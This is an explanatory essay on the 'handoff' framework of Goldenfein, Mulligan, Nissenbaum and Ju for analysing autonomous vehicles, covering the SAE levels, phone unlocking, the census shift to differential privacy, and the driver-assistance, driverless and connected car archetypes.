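# The handoff lens and autonomous vehicles: Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju on who does the driving

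## The paper and the account of automation it disputes

*Through the Handoff Lens: Competing Visions of Autonomous Futures* is an article about self-driving cars by Jake Goldenfein, Deirdre Mulligan, Helen Nissenbaum and Wendy Ju, published in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2020 (volume 35, starting at page 835). The four authors argue that handing a job such as driving to a machine changes much else, including who answers for a crash and what the person in the front seat is there to do. They also argue that these changes depend on the kind of self-driving car, so backing one kind over another is a political choice as well as a technical one.

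Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju use "handoff" to mean the transfer of a function, or part of one, from one component of a system to another of a different kind, such as from a person to software. Their handoff model, or handoff lens, is a method for finding out what else changes when this happens. They contrast it with a familiar account of the self-driving car, in which cars progress in a straight line from human control to machine control and the only open question is how soon engineers and regulators can remove the obstacles.

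### Four authors and two titles

Goldenfein is the lawyer of the group. He studies digital surveillance and the governance of automated decisions, and previously held a fellowship at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, according to Melbourne Law School's *Associate Professor Jake Goldenfein*. Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, works on privacy and technology policy. Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, writes on the ethics and politics of information technology; Internet Policy Review's *Helen Nissenbaum* lists *Privacy in Context* (2010) among her books. Ju, also at Cornell Tech, studies how people and automated vehicles interact, and has run experiments on how a car can return control to its driver.

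Ju joined late. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Through the Handoff Lens*, presented a first version at We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics and law, in April 2019, where Madeleine Elish led the discussion. That draft had a different subtitle: "Are Autonomous Vehicles No-Win for Driver-Passengers". (Anyone who goes looking for it should know that Goldenfein and colleagues' page on the conference site links to the draft under the title of another paper altogether, about autonomous weapons and war crimes.)

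A driver-passenger is someone in a car that does some or all of the driving, who may be a driver one minute and a passenger the next. The first subtitle focused on that person and suggested that every available option would leave them worse off. The summary of the draft has the same focus. In it, Goldenfein and colleagues called the interface between human and vehicle "largely determinative" of what each design means for its users, above all for their privacy, autonomy and responsibility. The published subtitle refers to rival futures instead of the driver-passenger, and the published abstract covers society at large as well as users.

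The argument broadened more than it changed direction. The draft already compared the visions of technology companies, carmakers and researchers, and sorted vehicles into driver-assistance cars, fully driverless cars and connected cars. Still, it is a little odd that the title shifted away from the person in the car just as a specialist in that subject joined the paper.

### The SAE levels

The account of automation that Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju dispute is clearest in the six-level scale that most people use to talk about self-driving cars. SAE International, a standards body that began as the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published the scale in 2014 in a document known as J3016. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Ng, 2024) explains the scale for lawyers and notes that both the United States and the European Union use it as a framework for regulation.

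| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed | Drives, and supervises the feature | Adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when the one ahead slows |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed together | Still counts as driving, and supervises throughout | Cadillac's Super Cruise |
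| 3 | Drives, in limited conditions | Need not drive while the system is on, but must do so when it asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 |
| 4 | Drives, in limited conditions, without ever needing a person to step in | Rides | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Drives in all the conditions a human driver could manage | Rides | None on the road |

The best example of Level 5 is fictional. Ng opens with David H. Keller's 1935 story "The Living Machine", in which old people cross the continent in driverless cars and blind people travel safely for the first time.

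The important break comes between Levels 2 and 3. SAE considers the person in the driver's seat to be driving a Level 2 car even when it steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but not a Level 3 car with the system on. Level 4 removes the need for anyone to be ready to step in. Unlike a Level 5 system, a Level 4 system is still limited to the conditions engineers built it for, such as certain streets or weather, which they call its operational design domain.

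SAE's committee had the limited aim of giving engineers a common vocabulary, after the US road safety regulator and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had each drawn up their own scale in 2013. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, are among the scale's sharper critics, but they credit it with giving engineers a way to describe technical differences between systems. The committee specified that the levels describe the automation of a task, not of a vehicle, and it defined the task as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and coping when something fails. In 2016 it added that a level belongs to a single feature, so one car may have features at several levels. In 2018 it added that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank anything by merit, sophistication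 or order of arrival.

On those terms the scale is useful, because a driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for a Level 3 one may look away from the road when only she is responsible for watching it.

### How the scale came to look like a timeline

SAE rejects in writing the reading that Goldenfein and his co-authors attack, but few people read the levels as SAE intends. A scale from zero to five looks like a scale of progress, and SAE put at the top a car that can drive in any conditions a human driver could manage. The highest level of the earlier German scale, "full automation", covered a system that could detect its own limits and bring the car to a safe state. SAE largely adopted the German levels, but it called its Level 4 "High Automation" and kept the name "Full Automation" for a new level above it, without such limits.

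Ng's own account shows how natural this reading is. His note appeared in the same law journal as the handoff article, four years later. He writes that Level 1 features "morph" into Level 2, that the role of driving "begins to shift" to the technology at Level 3, and that the future US law must prepare for is "inevitable". His definitions aren't wrong, but a reader comes away with a story about how cars will develop that SAE's categories do not contain.

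Stayton had already observed in *Driverless Dreams* that the idea of complete autonomy as the most valuable future, or even the only one worth discussing, is common among journalists and many engineers. Company statements have helped spread this idea. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, announced in 2017 that "fully self-driving cars are here", but a year later he told a panel that he was not sure anyone would ever reach Level 5.

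Stayton and Stilgoe give several reasons, apart from its politics, to think the line describes the technology poorly. One is that the numbers do not track difficulty. Level 3 may be harder to build than Level 4, because a Level 3 system depends on a person who has stopped paying attention and must start again at short notice. Another is that one number can cover very different machines. Level 4 included both Waymo's converted minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles that ran on their own infrastructure at Heathrow Airport. The shuttles never had a driver for software to replace, and their design was closer to that of the driverless trains that London's Docklands Light Railway has run since 1987.

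Their most telling point for the handoff article is that the scale's levels measure only how much of the driving a vehicle does for itself. They leave out data links between vehicles, detailed maps and roads fitted with sensors, although these may do as much to make automated driving work. A connected car, which drives by exchanging data with other vehicles and with the road, therefore has no natural place on the scale. Someone who thinks only in levels will see it as a driverless car with extra equipment, and will be slow to ask who runs the network.

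Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju object that the driver-assistance car, the driverless car and the connected car are three destinations, each of which some group of companies or institutions would like to reach and stop at. On this view, a driver-assistance car is a finished product designed around a particular idea of what drivers are for, rather than a driverless car that engineers have yet to complete. Forlano (2019) similarly noticed that "driverless", "self-driving" and "connected" can sound like synonyms but sometimes name competing technological systems. If there are several destinations, "how far along are we?" is a bad question, and people who keep asking it will overlook the choice between them.

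The line from driver assistance to driverless cars has some basis, however. Tesla sells driver-assistance software to car owners and presents it as the forerunner of a car that needs no driver, so for at least one large company the two are stages of a single plan. The argument made by Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju allows for firms moving from one kind of vehicle to the other. It requires only that the move is a decision with winners and losers, not an automatic result of the technology.

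Other critics of the levels have worried mainly about safety. In *Unsafe at Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) draw on nearly 70 years of research to argue that automating everything possible and leaving the rest to a human is dangerous, and that the resulting crashes are foreseeable and not wholly the driver's fault. Better engineering could in principle resolve these safety concerns, but it could not fully resolve those of Goldenfein and his co-authors, since a car that never crashed could still keep records of its passengers' journeys or leave them with no say over the route.

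### Values in design

The article draws on an older idea, that technical designs favour some values, and some people, over others. The best-known statement of it is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which researchers on self-driving cars still cite, for instance in *Beyond Driving* (2026). One of Winner's cases is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed to replace picking by hand. It cut the cost of picking but was so expensive that only large farms could use it well, and within about a decade the number of tomato growers in the state fell from roughly 4,000 to 600. Winner did not think that anyone had plotted this. The machine suited one way of organising farms, and farms organised otherwise went under. His more famous case does depend on a motive. Robert Moses supposedly had road bridges on Long Island built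 too low for buses so as to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches, a claim historians have disputed ever since.

The tomato harvester also shows why scholars in this tradition speak of sociotechnical systems. A sociotechnical system consists of the people, machines, rules and organisations that together perform a function. Someone who studied only the harvester would miss the growers who lost their farms. For driving, the system includes the driver, the car, the road, the traffic lights, the licensing office, the police and the insurer.

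Nissenbaum had spent years on the practical side of this idea, asking how designers can take account of values; *Values at Play in Digital Games* (2014), which she wrote with Mary Flanagan, applies this work to games. She and Mulligan then turned to the case where one part of a system replaces another, in a chapter called *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*. Engineers like to build systems from modules so that they can swap one part without disturbing the others. Mulligan and Nissenbaum argue that such a swap can still change the system's ethics and politics. For example, a bus driver who collects fares and an electronic gate both make passengers pay, but only the driver can let on a child who has lost her money, and a gate that reads travel cards can also record who went where.

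### Two meanings of "handoff"

One drawback of the word "handoff" is that people who study automated driving were already using it for something else. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who drive partly automated cars, uses "control handoffs" to mean the moments when the system returns control to the driver. One driver in the study recalled that his system had turned off on a six-lane highway in heavy traffic. Another complained that the lightest touch on the brake pedal disengaged the system. "Takeover" is a clearer name for such a moment.

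Research on human-computer interaction has also traditionally treated a "handover" as the moment when control passes from one party to another, according to Uppsala University's *New publication on handovers in human computer interaction* (2025). The Uppsala researchers want to widen the term to cover the organisations and tasks around that moment, which brings them closer to Goldenfein and his co-authors. But they still start from an exchange between two parties, whereas the handoff model starts from a change in what a system is made of.

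A takeover lasts seconds and usually passes control from machine to person. The handoffs in the article mostly go from person to machine, and a driver may never notice them. When a carmaker fits a model with lane centring and adaptive cruise control that work together, it hands part of the steering and speed control to software before any customer drives the car. The driver later has to be ready to take over on the highway only because of that earlier handoff.

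## The handoff model and its central argument

Mulligan and Nissenbaum's examples of handoffs in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* include using software to label images, write text or predict what people will do. They wanted a way to describe what such a handoff changes besides performance.

The model has five elements. Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, attach a plain question to each:

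- Functions: what does the system do, and what does each part of it contribute? Mulligan and Nissenbaum count the goal as part of a function, but also "how it does what it does", as an engineer would explain it.
- Components: which people and things do the work?
- Connections: which components act on which others?
- Modes: in what way does one component act on another? It might use physical force, for example, or an instruction or a penalty.
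- Triggers: what prompted the handoff?

Connections and modes are easy to confuse. A locked door and a "staff only" sign both act on the same visitor, so a diagram of connections would look the same for each. But their modes differ, since the door works by force and the sign by instruction. A visitor trying to escape a fire could ignore the sign but not the door.

### Unlocking a phone

Mulligan and Nissenbaum apply the model to phone unlocking. According to Abdu and colleagues' summary of the example, passcodes, and later biometric checks such as fingerprint readers, changed what developers and users each had to do, as well as the threats to privacy.

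Anyone who picks up a phone with no lock can use it. The owner protects it by keeping hold of it, and relies on other people's manners when she leaves it on a table. Once phones held email, photographs and bank details, this protection was too weak, which was enough to trigger the switch to a passcode. A passcode adds two components, a secret and the software that checks it, and the software takes over part of the guarding. The owner now has to choose a code, remember it and decide who else may know it, while the developer has to decide how many wrong guesses to allow and what to do for people who forget. A thief now needs more than the phone, but someone who watches the owner type the code can still get in.

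Fingerprint and face recognition do the same job as a passcode in another mode, by measuring the owner's body instead of having her enter something she knows. She no longer has to remember anything, but someone can press her finger to the sensor against her will or while she is asleep. She can also tell someone else a passcode and change it later, but she can't do either with a fingerprint. The developer has more to decide, including how close a match must be and where to store the print. Only part of the function passes to the sensor, because the passcode still always works on an iPhone and the operating system requires it in some situations where security matters most.

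The change of mode can matter in court. A Minnesota appeals court held that unlocking a phone with a fingerprint is no more "testimonial" than giving a blood sample, so the constitutional protection against self-incrimination did not apply. Techdirt concluded in *State Appeals Court Says Unlocking A Phone With A Fingerprint Doesn't Violate* that a passcode might protect an owner better against the police. The ruling does not settle the law for the whole country, but it shows how a change of component can alter someone's legal position without any change in the law. The law already distinguished between what people know and what their bodies reveal, and replacing a passcode with a fingerprint sensor means the phone is unlocked by the owner's body instead of the owner's knowledge.

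Which lock is more secure therefore depends on who is trying to get in. Security researchers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, according to *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020), a survey of the field. The survey sorts the ways of proving identity by whether they rely on something a person knows, has, is or does, and reports that no single method has become the standard for phones.

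### The argument against functional equivalence

Functional equivalence is the assumption that a replacement that does the same job leaves the rest of the system as it was. The case against it runs in four steps:

1. Components of different kinds can do the same job.
2. They do it in different modes, and other components have to change to fit.
3. Those changes affect who has power, who is answerable and what is known about whom.
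4. So a replacement that does the same job need not preserve the system's values.

Mulligan and Nissenbaum accept the first step of the argument, as do the engineers they are arguing against, since nobody would build from interchangeable parts without believing it. The second step is a claim about what happens in practice. In the 2019 draft of the article on self-driving cars, Goldenfein and colleagues describe it as a change in the "identity and operation" of the components, including the human ones.

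*The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) provides some evidence for the second step from office work. It studies user-experience designers, who plan how people will interact with software, as AI tools arrived in their workplaces. The tools were supposed to make work faster and lighter. But they also unsettled the teams' commitments to rigour and shared responsibility, and some designers became unsure of their place in the team or their future careers. Somebody also had to do the extra coordination. Comparing only the time taken to produce a design would have missed all of these effects.

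The third step doesn't follow automatically from the second. A phone owner who learns to hold her thumb at a certain angle has adjusted to the sensor, but no value is at stake. Anyone using the argument therefore has to show, case by case, that an adjustment shifts power, answerability or knowledge. The idea that such shifts are common is not very controversial, even among enthusiasts for automation. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, observes that even on Susskind's account of legal work, handing tasks to machines creates "new seats of power".

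Mulligan and Nissenbaum conclude only that swapping interchangeable parts can change a system's values. They do not have to show that every swap does so, or that the change is for the worse.

### The US census

Abdu and colleagues applied the model to the US Census Bureau's change in how it protected people's answers for the 2020 census. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, so it alters the data before publishing any tables. Up to 2010, Bureau statisticians did this mainly by swapping records and suppressing some figures. In 2020, software instead added random noise to the counts, following a mathematical standard called differential privacy.

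The standard limits how much any one person's answers can affect what the Bureau publishes. Suppose that two sets of data, D and D′, differ in one person's record. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. If ε is 5, the same change can multiply that probability by as much as 148. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the tables less accurate.

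Abdu and her co-authors worked only from public documents and interviewed nobody. Their sources included the Bureau's technical papers and blog posts, workshop and advisory committee reports, and letters from groups that use census data. One of the four had also taken part in the process.

They identify several triggers. Computer scientists had invented differential privacy in 2006, which made the change possible. The Bureau was also worried that faster computers and richer outside data would let someone identify people in its tables. Latanya Sweeney had shown in 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify almost 90 percent of the people in the 1990 census, and the Bureau's experimental attacks on its own tables convinced it that the danger was real. They also cite a fashion for solving policy problems with computer science, which is harder to establish as a trigger.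 They show that it existed when the Bureau made its decision, but not that it influenced anyone who made it.

The first change was in who the experts were. Under the old system, statisticians debated which records to swap and which tables to suppress, then judged how well the result protected people. Differential privacy replaced many of those decisions with a few abstract ones, chiefly how large ε should be and how to divide it among the tables, and it came with a proof of protection in advance. Theoretical computer scientists joined the working groups and took on some of the design, while demographers and political advocates who had understood the old arrangements could no longer follow the process. The National Congress of American Indians complained that the Bureau's consultations with tribes were far too technical to be meaningful.

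The role of secrecy changed too. The old methods protected people only as long as outsiders didn't know the details, because an attacker who knew them could have undone the alterations. Differential privacy protects people even when everyone can read the algorithm. The Bureau published its source code, and between 2018 and 2021 it released six sets of demonstration data, made by running the 2010 census through the new system. Adding noise can produce impossible figures, such as a place with −48.12 inhabitants, and a later step removed them. But the Bureau at first withheld the data from before this step, although more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for it in 2021. It released a version based on the 2010 census in April 2023.

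The published counts also changed. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau had reported several figures exactly as counted, including the total population of each census block, the smallest area it uses (there were over 11 million in 2010). Exact counts fit badly with differential privacy, because if one more resident is certain to raise the published figure by one, no finite ε can describe that resident's protection. So for 2020 the Bureau altered the reported population of every area smaller than a state. The National Congress of American Indians had asked for exact state-level figures on tribal areas, but the Bureau refused. Governments use census figures to allocate money and political representation, so choosing which counts to leave unaltered partly means choosing whose needs come first.

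Abdu and colleagues argue that the system's function changed, although it appeared to stay the same because the system still kept people's answers confidential. The Bureau now meant something different by confidentiality. It wanted a guarantee against attacks not yet devised, which would also give it plausible deniability if someone later misused the data. It measured privacy by ε and treated the usefulness of the data largely as a matter of accuracy. The new system also allowed outsiders to inspect it, which the old one could not safely have done.

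Inspection had mixed results. At one workshop, data users helped the Bureau see that the clean-up step was distorting the figures, and the Bureau changed its design. It also settled on a much higher ε than it had first proposed, which it said was in response to users' comments. But many people who had treated earlier census tables as fact learned that the Bureau had been altering those too. Some organisers who encourage people to take part in the census asked why they should bother if the results would be so noisy. In March 2021 Alabama sued, alleging that the Bureau had "intentionally skewed" the data that states use to draw electoral districts.

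This case refutes functional equivalence as a general rule, since one counterexample is enough, but it cannot show how often handoffs have such effects. The Bureau's switch was also unusually contentious, which is partly why there were so many documents to study. A less contentious replacement might have disturbed much less.

It is harder to say how much the model itself contributed. Other scholars, notably danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, had already written about the controversy, and Abdu and her co-authors rely on their work for several of these points. A careful historian might have found most of the same things without the model. This was also not an independent test, because Mulligan was one of the four authors. Abdu and her co-authors credit Richmond Wong with an earlier use of the model, on how organisations adopt design practices, but Mulligan had chaired the committee for Wong's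 2020 Berkeley dissertation, *Values by Design Imaginaries*. A better test would come from people who did not help develop the model.

### Objections

The model seems to have drawn little published criticism, but Mulligan and Nissenbaum's argument could be seen as trivial, showing only that things are connected. Every change to a system alters something, so anyone who searches for long enough will find a component that had to adjust (the second step) and a value that the adjustment affected (the third).

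The conclusion is modest, but people do act on the assumption that it denies. The Census Bureau presented differential privacy as a modern and more powerful way of doing what it had always done, and many of the people who relied on its figures were unprepared for the other changes it brought. An analyst can also use the model to find what stays the same. Abdu and colleagues report that the outside groups the Bureau worked with hardly changed, and that it kept estimating answers for people who had not responded. If a phone maker replaced one fingerprint sensor with a faster one of the same kind, an analyst should expect to find that very little else had changed.

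The model has no threshold for when a change is large enough to matter. An analysis can fairly be called trivial if it reports that "values have shifted" without specifying whose values, in which direction and by how much.

The word "function" raises a more awkward difficulty. Mulligan and Nissenbaum include in a function how a component does its job. By that definition, a passcode and a fingerprint reader have different functions because they work differently, so there was never any equivalence to argue against. A critic could add that designers should simply define the function fully at the start. If the Bureau had written down "keep answers confidential, publish exact block counts and let demographers follow the method", it would have seen at once, without the handoff model, that differential privacy did not fit.

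The first half of this is mostly a matter of wording. The argument works if the first step is about the job in the narrow sense, such as keeping strangers out of a phone, and the conclusion is about everything else the old component did. The second half is right in principle, because somebody with a complete definition of the function would not need the model, but nobody starts with one. *The proliferation of functions*, an article on how people describe systems, points out that any statement of "the" function of a system is a selection from many possible ones. People tend to notice what a component did for them only after it is gone, as the Bureau's data users did with exact block counts. The handoff model is best understood as a procedure for writing the fuller definition before the component is gone.

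Some of the changes the handoff model reveals would not belong in a definition of a system's function. A designer would not list keeping the owner's secret out of reach of a court order among the functions of a passcode, yet some owners lost that protection when they switched to a fingerprint.

The last objection is that the model reveals values without ranking them. This doesn't refute any of the four steps, because none of them claims that one arrangement is better than another, but it limits how the conclusion can be used. For example, one person choosing how to lock a phone may worry about thieves who watch her type, while another worries about the police. An analyst can tell both what a fingerprint reader would change, but the first has a reason to want one and the second has a reason to avoid it.

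Mulligan and Nissenbaum offer the model as a way to make ethically relevant changes noticeable, and any ranking has to come from another source. For privacy, Nissenbaum has her own theory, under which a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Abdu and her co-authors recommend, among other things, that agencies invite the public to debate values and policy as well as technical settings. They base that advice on a belief in public participation that they already held when they studied the census, and did not derive it from the five elements.

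Choosing what to look for also involves some ranking. An analyst who cares about tribal representation will examine the counts for tribal areas, while one who cares mainly about identity theft may never look at them. The Bureau had to decide whether exact figures for those areas were worth a weaker guarantee of confidentiality. Abdu and colleagues make a good case that this was a decision about values, however technical it looked. To say whether the Bureau decided wrongly, they would need an account of what the Bureau owes small communities, which the handoff model does not supply.

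## Three kinds of autonomous vehicle and what each asks of people

Goldenfein, Mulligan, Nissenbaum and Ju apply the handoff model to three archetypes, or idealised kinds of vehicle: the driver-assistance car, the fully driverless car and the connected car.

Carmakers have disagreed about which of these futures to pursue, and some have sided with technology firms. *Passing the Driving Baton*, a guide to liability by the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, grouped Ford with Google as companies that wanted to skip cars that drive themselves only part of the time. General Motors, BMW, Volvo and Tesla preferred to automate gradually, though General Motors was backing both approaches, since it had bought the driverless-taxi developer Cruise in 2016. What a company plans to sell predicts its approach better than its industry does, because firms that sell cars to drivers have a reason to keep drivers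 that firms selling rides lack.

### Driver-assistance cars

In a driver-assistance car, cameras and radar follow the lane and the vehicle ahead, and software adjusts the steering and speed. The driver still watches the road, chooses the route and deals with anything unusual. She also has a new task, checking that the software is steering properly. The carmaker in turn has to check that she is paying attention. General Motors' Super Cruise does this with a camera on the steering column that follows the driver's head and eyes.

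The car has an ordinary interface with some additions, such as a light to show that the system is on and a chime or vibration to call the driver back. The driver can usually tell whether the software is steering, but she has much more difficulty telling what it has failed to detect, which is what she most needs to know.

The driver of a partly automated car keeps most of her freedom, because she can override the system at any time. She also keeps the responsibility, since with these systems "humans remain responsible for all driving operations" (Shift Magazine, 2019). But she gives up some privacy, because a camera monitors her face. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* describes people who drive these cars as users of the system, objects of its monitoring and its possible victims, all at the same time.

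A Level 3 car fits this archetype badly because its occupant may stop driving until the system alerts her to take over. Shift Magazine listed some questions carmakers then had to settle: whether she may watch a video, how long she should have to respond, and what happens if she doesn't. These design choices also affect who is to blame for a crash. If the car gives her ten seconds to take over and hits something after six, a court has to decide who was driving.

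### Fully driverless cars and Google's 2013 tests

Google at first planned a car that would drive itself most of the time and occasionally need a human. In 2013 it lent such cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew about the cameras. Some climbed into the back seat while the car was moving, according to the journalist John Markoff, whom DSHR's Blog quotes in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026). John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told reporters that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep, at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour.

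Google responded by dropping the takeover. Its 2014 prototype was a slow car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The software had already driven roughly 700,000 miles, according to Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*.

In the handoff model's terms, the trigger for the redesign was the behaviour of a human component. Google had handed the steering to the car but meant its employees to keep monitoring. The employees handed that over too, on their own initiative, and the company then redesigned the car around their behaviour.

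The tests are good evidence that people stop watching a car that drives well, particularly because the participants knew the technology was unfinished. They are weaker evidence that removing the driver is the right solution, since General Motors faced the same problem and instead installed a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. Google also released anecdotes rather than data, and Krafcik told the story after the project had become Waymo and was promoting driverless cars.

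The occupant of a fully driverless car is a passenger, and usually a customer. She can set a destination, follow the route on a screen and ask the car to pull over, but she can't steer round a pothole or decide to run late rather than drive in heavy rain. The company decides where the car may go, how cautiously it drives and how long to keep the recordings. (Its staff may also help the car from a distance.)

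Whether a passenger in a driverless taxi gains or loses autonomy depends on what she could do before. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, argue that driving automation can both support and restrict autonomy, and they separate control over driving decisions from the freedom to pursue a good life. A passenger who used to drive loses that control. A blind passenger never had it, and she can now visit a friend across town without asking for a lift.

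In this archetype, responsibility moves furthest from the people in the car, because they do nothing that could cause a crash, except perhaps open a door. The obvious candidates to bear it are the manufacturer and the company that runs the service, which may be the same firm.

### Connected cars

In the simplest kind of connected system, each car broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second, so a car approaching a blind corner can detect another that its cameras can't see. In 2016 the US road safety regulator proposed requiring this of new cars, but it later dropped the plan.

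Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, went further and designed a junction with no traffic lights. An approaching car sends the junction's computer a request with its expected arrival time, speed and lane. The computer divides the junction into small squares and calculates which ones the car would occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moment, it grants the request. Otherwise the car slows down and sends another request.

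In such a system, the junction controls part of the driving. Whether the occupant is a driver who receives warnings or a passenger who does nothing, she cannot easily see why her car slowed down. Another car may have booked first, or the city may have given priority to buses. Whoever writes the booking rules decides whose time matters most, a power that neither drivers nor carmakers have on an ordinary road.

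A driverless-taxi company knows a great deal about its own customers, but a network could follow every car on the road, including those whose owners never agreed to its terms. Engineers can reduce this privacy risk by making cars change their digital identifiers often, but they can do less to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a car brakes too late because a message arrived late, the fault might lie with the carmaker, the road authority, the network operator or the owner of the car that sent the message.

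### A pedestrian at an unmarked crossing

A hypothetical example that is not from the article makes the three kinds of vehicle easier to compare. A woman steps towards the road at a corner with no painted lines or signal. In most US states the corner is still a legal crossing, and cars must give way to her.

| Car | Who notices her | Who decides whether to stop | What gets recorded | Who answers first for a mistake |
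|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The driver | The driver | Little, unless there is a crash | The driver |
| Driver-assistance | The driver, and perhaps the car's cameras | The driver, although software may brake first | Some data on the car, and sometimes on where the driver was looking | The driver, who may in turn blame the carmaker |
| Fully driverless | The car's sensors | Software, within limits that the company set in advance | Detailed images of the street, and often of the cabin | The company |
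| Connected | The car, a roadside sensor or a signal from her phone | Software in the car, beside the road or both | Messages and images, held by several organisations | Hard to say before an investigation |

A pedestrian waiting to cross in front of a conventional car can look at the driver, and the driver can wave her across. In a driver-assistance car, the person she looks at may not be controlling the speed, and may think the software has already detected her. A driverless car has no driver for her to look at or to wave her across.

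The driverless car also changes when the decision happens. A human driver decides at the corner whether to slow down, whereas the company's engineers decided months earlier how sure the software must be that someone intends to cross before the car slows. If they set the threshold low, passengers will complain of constant braking, and if they set it high, people on foot will have to wait or take a chance. The woman waiting to cross is affected either way, but she isn't a customer and had no part in the choice.

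With connected cars, unlike the other two kinds, a pedestrian may be safer carrying a phone that is switched on and sending her location. If the system relies on those signals, a child without a phone is harder to detect, and a lawyer might one day argue that an adult without one was careless. Dresner and Stone's basic design makes no provision for pedestrians, because they can't book squares of the intersection.

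The recordings matter most after a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mattioli (2018) points out in *Autonomy in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that investigators relied on Uber to share the data its car had recorded. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the employee who sat in the driver's seat as a backup, not the company. Because it had a backup driver, the car was not fully driverless, and the case shows how blame can stay with a person even when software does much of the driving.

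### How much the interface settles

Goldenfein and colleagues claimed in the draft that the interface largely determines the consequences for users. They reasoned that each archetype's new division of roles is built into the controls, screens and signals through which a car and its occupant interact.

The claim is most convincing for autonomy. Once Google removed the steering wheel, the occupant could no longer drive, and no change in law or company policy could have restored that ability. In the model's terms, the missing wheel physically constrains the passenger, whereas a driver-assistance car's chime only signals an instruction.

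The interface matters less for responsibility. A warning that comes too late is a reason to blame the carmaker, but the same warning could have different legal effects in two countries. The claim is largely wrong for privacy. Two driverless taxis could have identical seats, screens and buttons while one company deletes its cabin video after a day and the other keeps it for years, and a passenger could not tell them apart. Both companies have also filmed the woman at the corner, who never uses the interface.

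The abstract of the published article does not repeat the claim, and attributes the consequences to how each archetype redistributes driving among people and machines. The authors may still believe it, since an abstract can't include every point and Ju specialises in interfaces. But the broader version is easier to defend. It treats the interface as one place to look for a shift in roles, alongside the company's servers, the insurance policy and the kerb.

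### Whether the archetypes overlap

One could object that no real car belongs to just one archetype. The best evidence for this is Tennant and Stilgoe's *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), which draws on some 50 interviews about what self-driving cars depend on. The interviews took place in North America and Europe between 2019 and 2021 and lasted about an hour each. Sixteen interviewees worked in research and development at self-driving companies and six at carmakers; others were academics or policymakers.

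One interviewee who had taken part in a US military research agency's contest for driverless vehicles recalled that it produced a philosophy of leaving the roads alone and making a single car intelligent enough to cope with the world as it is. Copying that car would then cost almost nothing.

The interviewees described their actual vehicles quite differently. Most developers used maps, accurate to the centimetre, of the fixed objects a car should encounter. A former employee of a self-driving company said that if a windstorm knocked a traffic light sideways, the light would no longer match the map and the car could stop dead. Another interviewee said that individual cars only record data and send it to central software, which does the learning for the whole fleet. Elon Musk had dismissed detailed maps as a bad idea, but Tennant and Stilgoe note that Tesla later admitted to building maps from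 its own cars' data. Human help was just as common, and engineers joked that you could recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front.

Most of these people had an interest in making their cars sound independent, so their admissions carry some weight. If they are right, the fully driverless car is also a connected car, and for a long time it also had a driver.

Ju (2025) dates the published handoff article to July 2021, although its journal volume is for 2020. Tennant and Stilgoe's study appeared in August 2021, so neither could respond to the other. But a standard reply goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type deliberately exaggerates certain features of a thing so that people can compare messy cases with it. Finding an office where people sometimes bend the rules doesn't refute Weber's ideal bureaucracy. An ideal type is useful if it helps someone notice what a particular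 case has and lacks.

The archetypes can do this if the analyst asks what a car's driving depends on. A driverless taxi that loses its data link can still use its own sensors to brake for the woman at the corner, but a car at Dresner and Stone's junction can't safely enter without permission. Both use networks, but only the second has handed part of the driving to the network. ACC Docket's *A Method to the Madness* draws similar distinctions for in-house counsel, warning that cars that share passengers' data, cars that drive without human input and cars that only assist carry different liabilities.

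This reply is only partly successful. Tennant and Stilgoe found three strategies among developers: collecting ever more data, mastering one place at a time, and simplifying the places where the cars drive. A company that follows the third may want separate lanes or fewer people crossing the road. Its cars could look just like those of a company that follows the first, and both would count as fully driverless, but cities and people on foot would have to adapt far more to its cars. That difference may matter more to a pedestrian than the difference between archetypes.

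### Freedom, privacy and liability

In *The Costs of Self-Driving Cars* (Yale Journal of Law and Technology), Boeglin argues that regulators should consider privacy, autonomy and responsibility together. Under the law of agency and product liability, whether a company is liable for a car's accidents may depend on how much control over the car, and access to it, the company keeps after the sale. So users who keep more freedom and privacy may also keep more liability.

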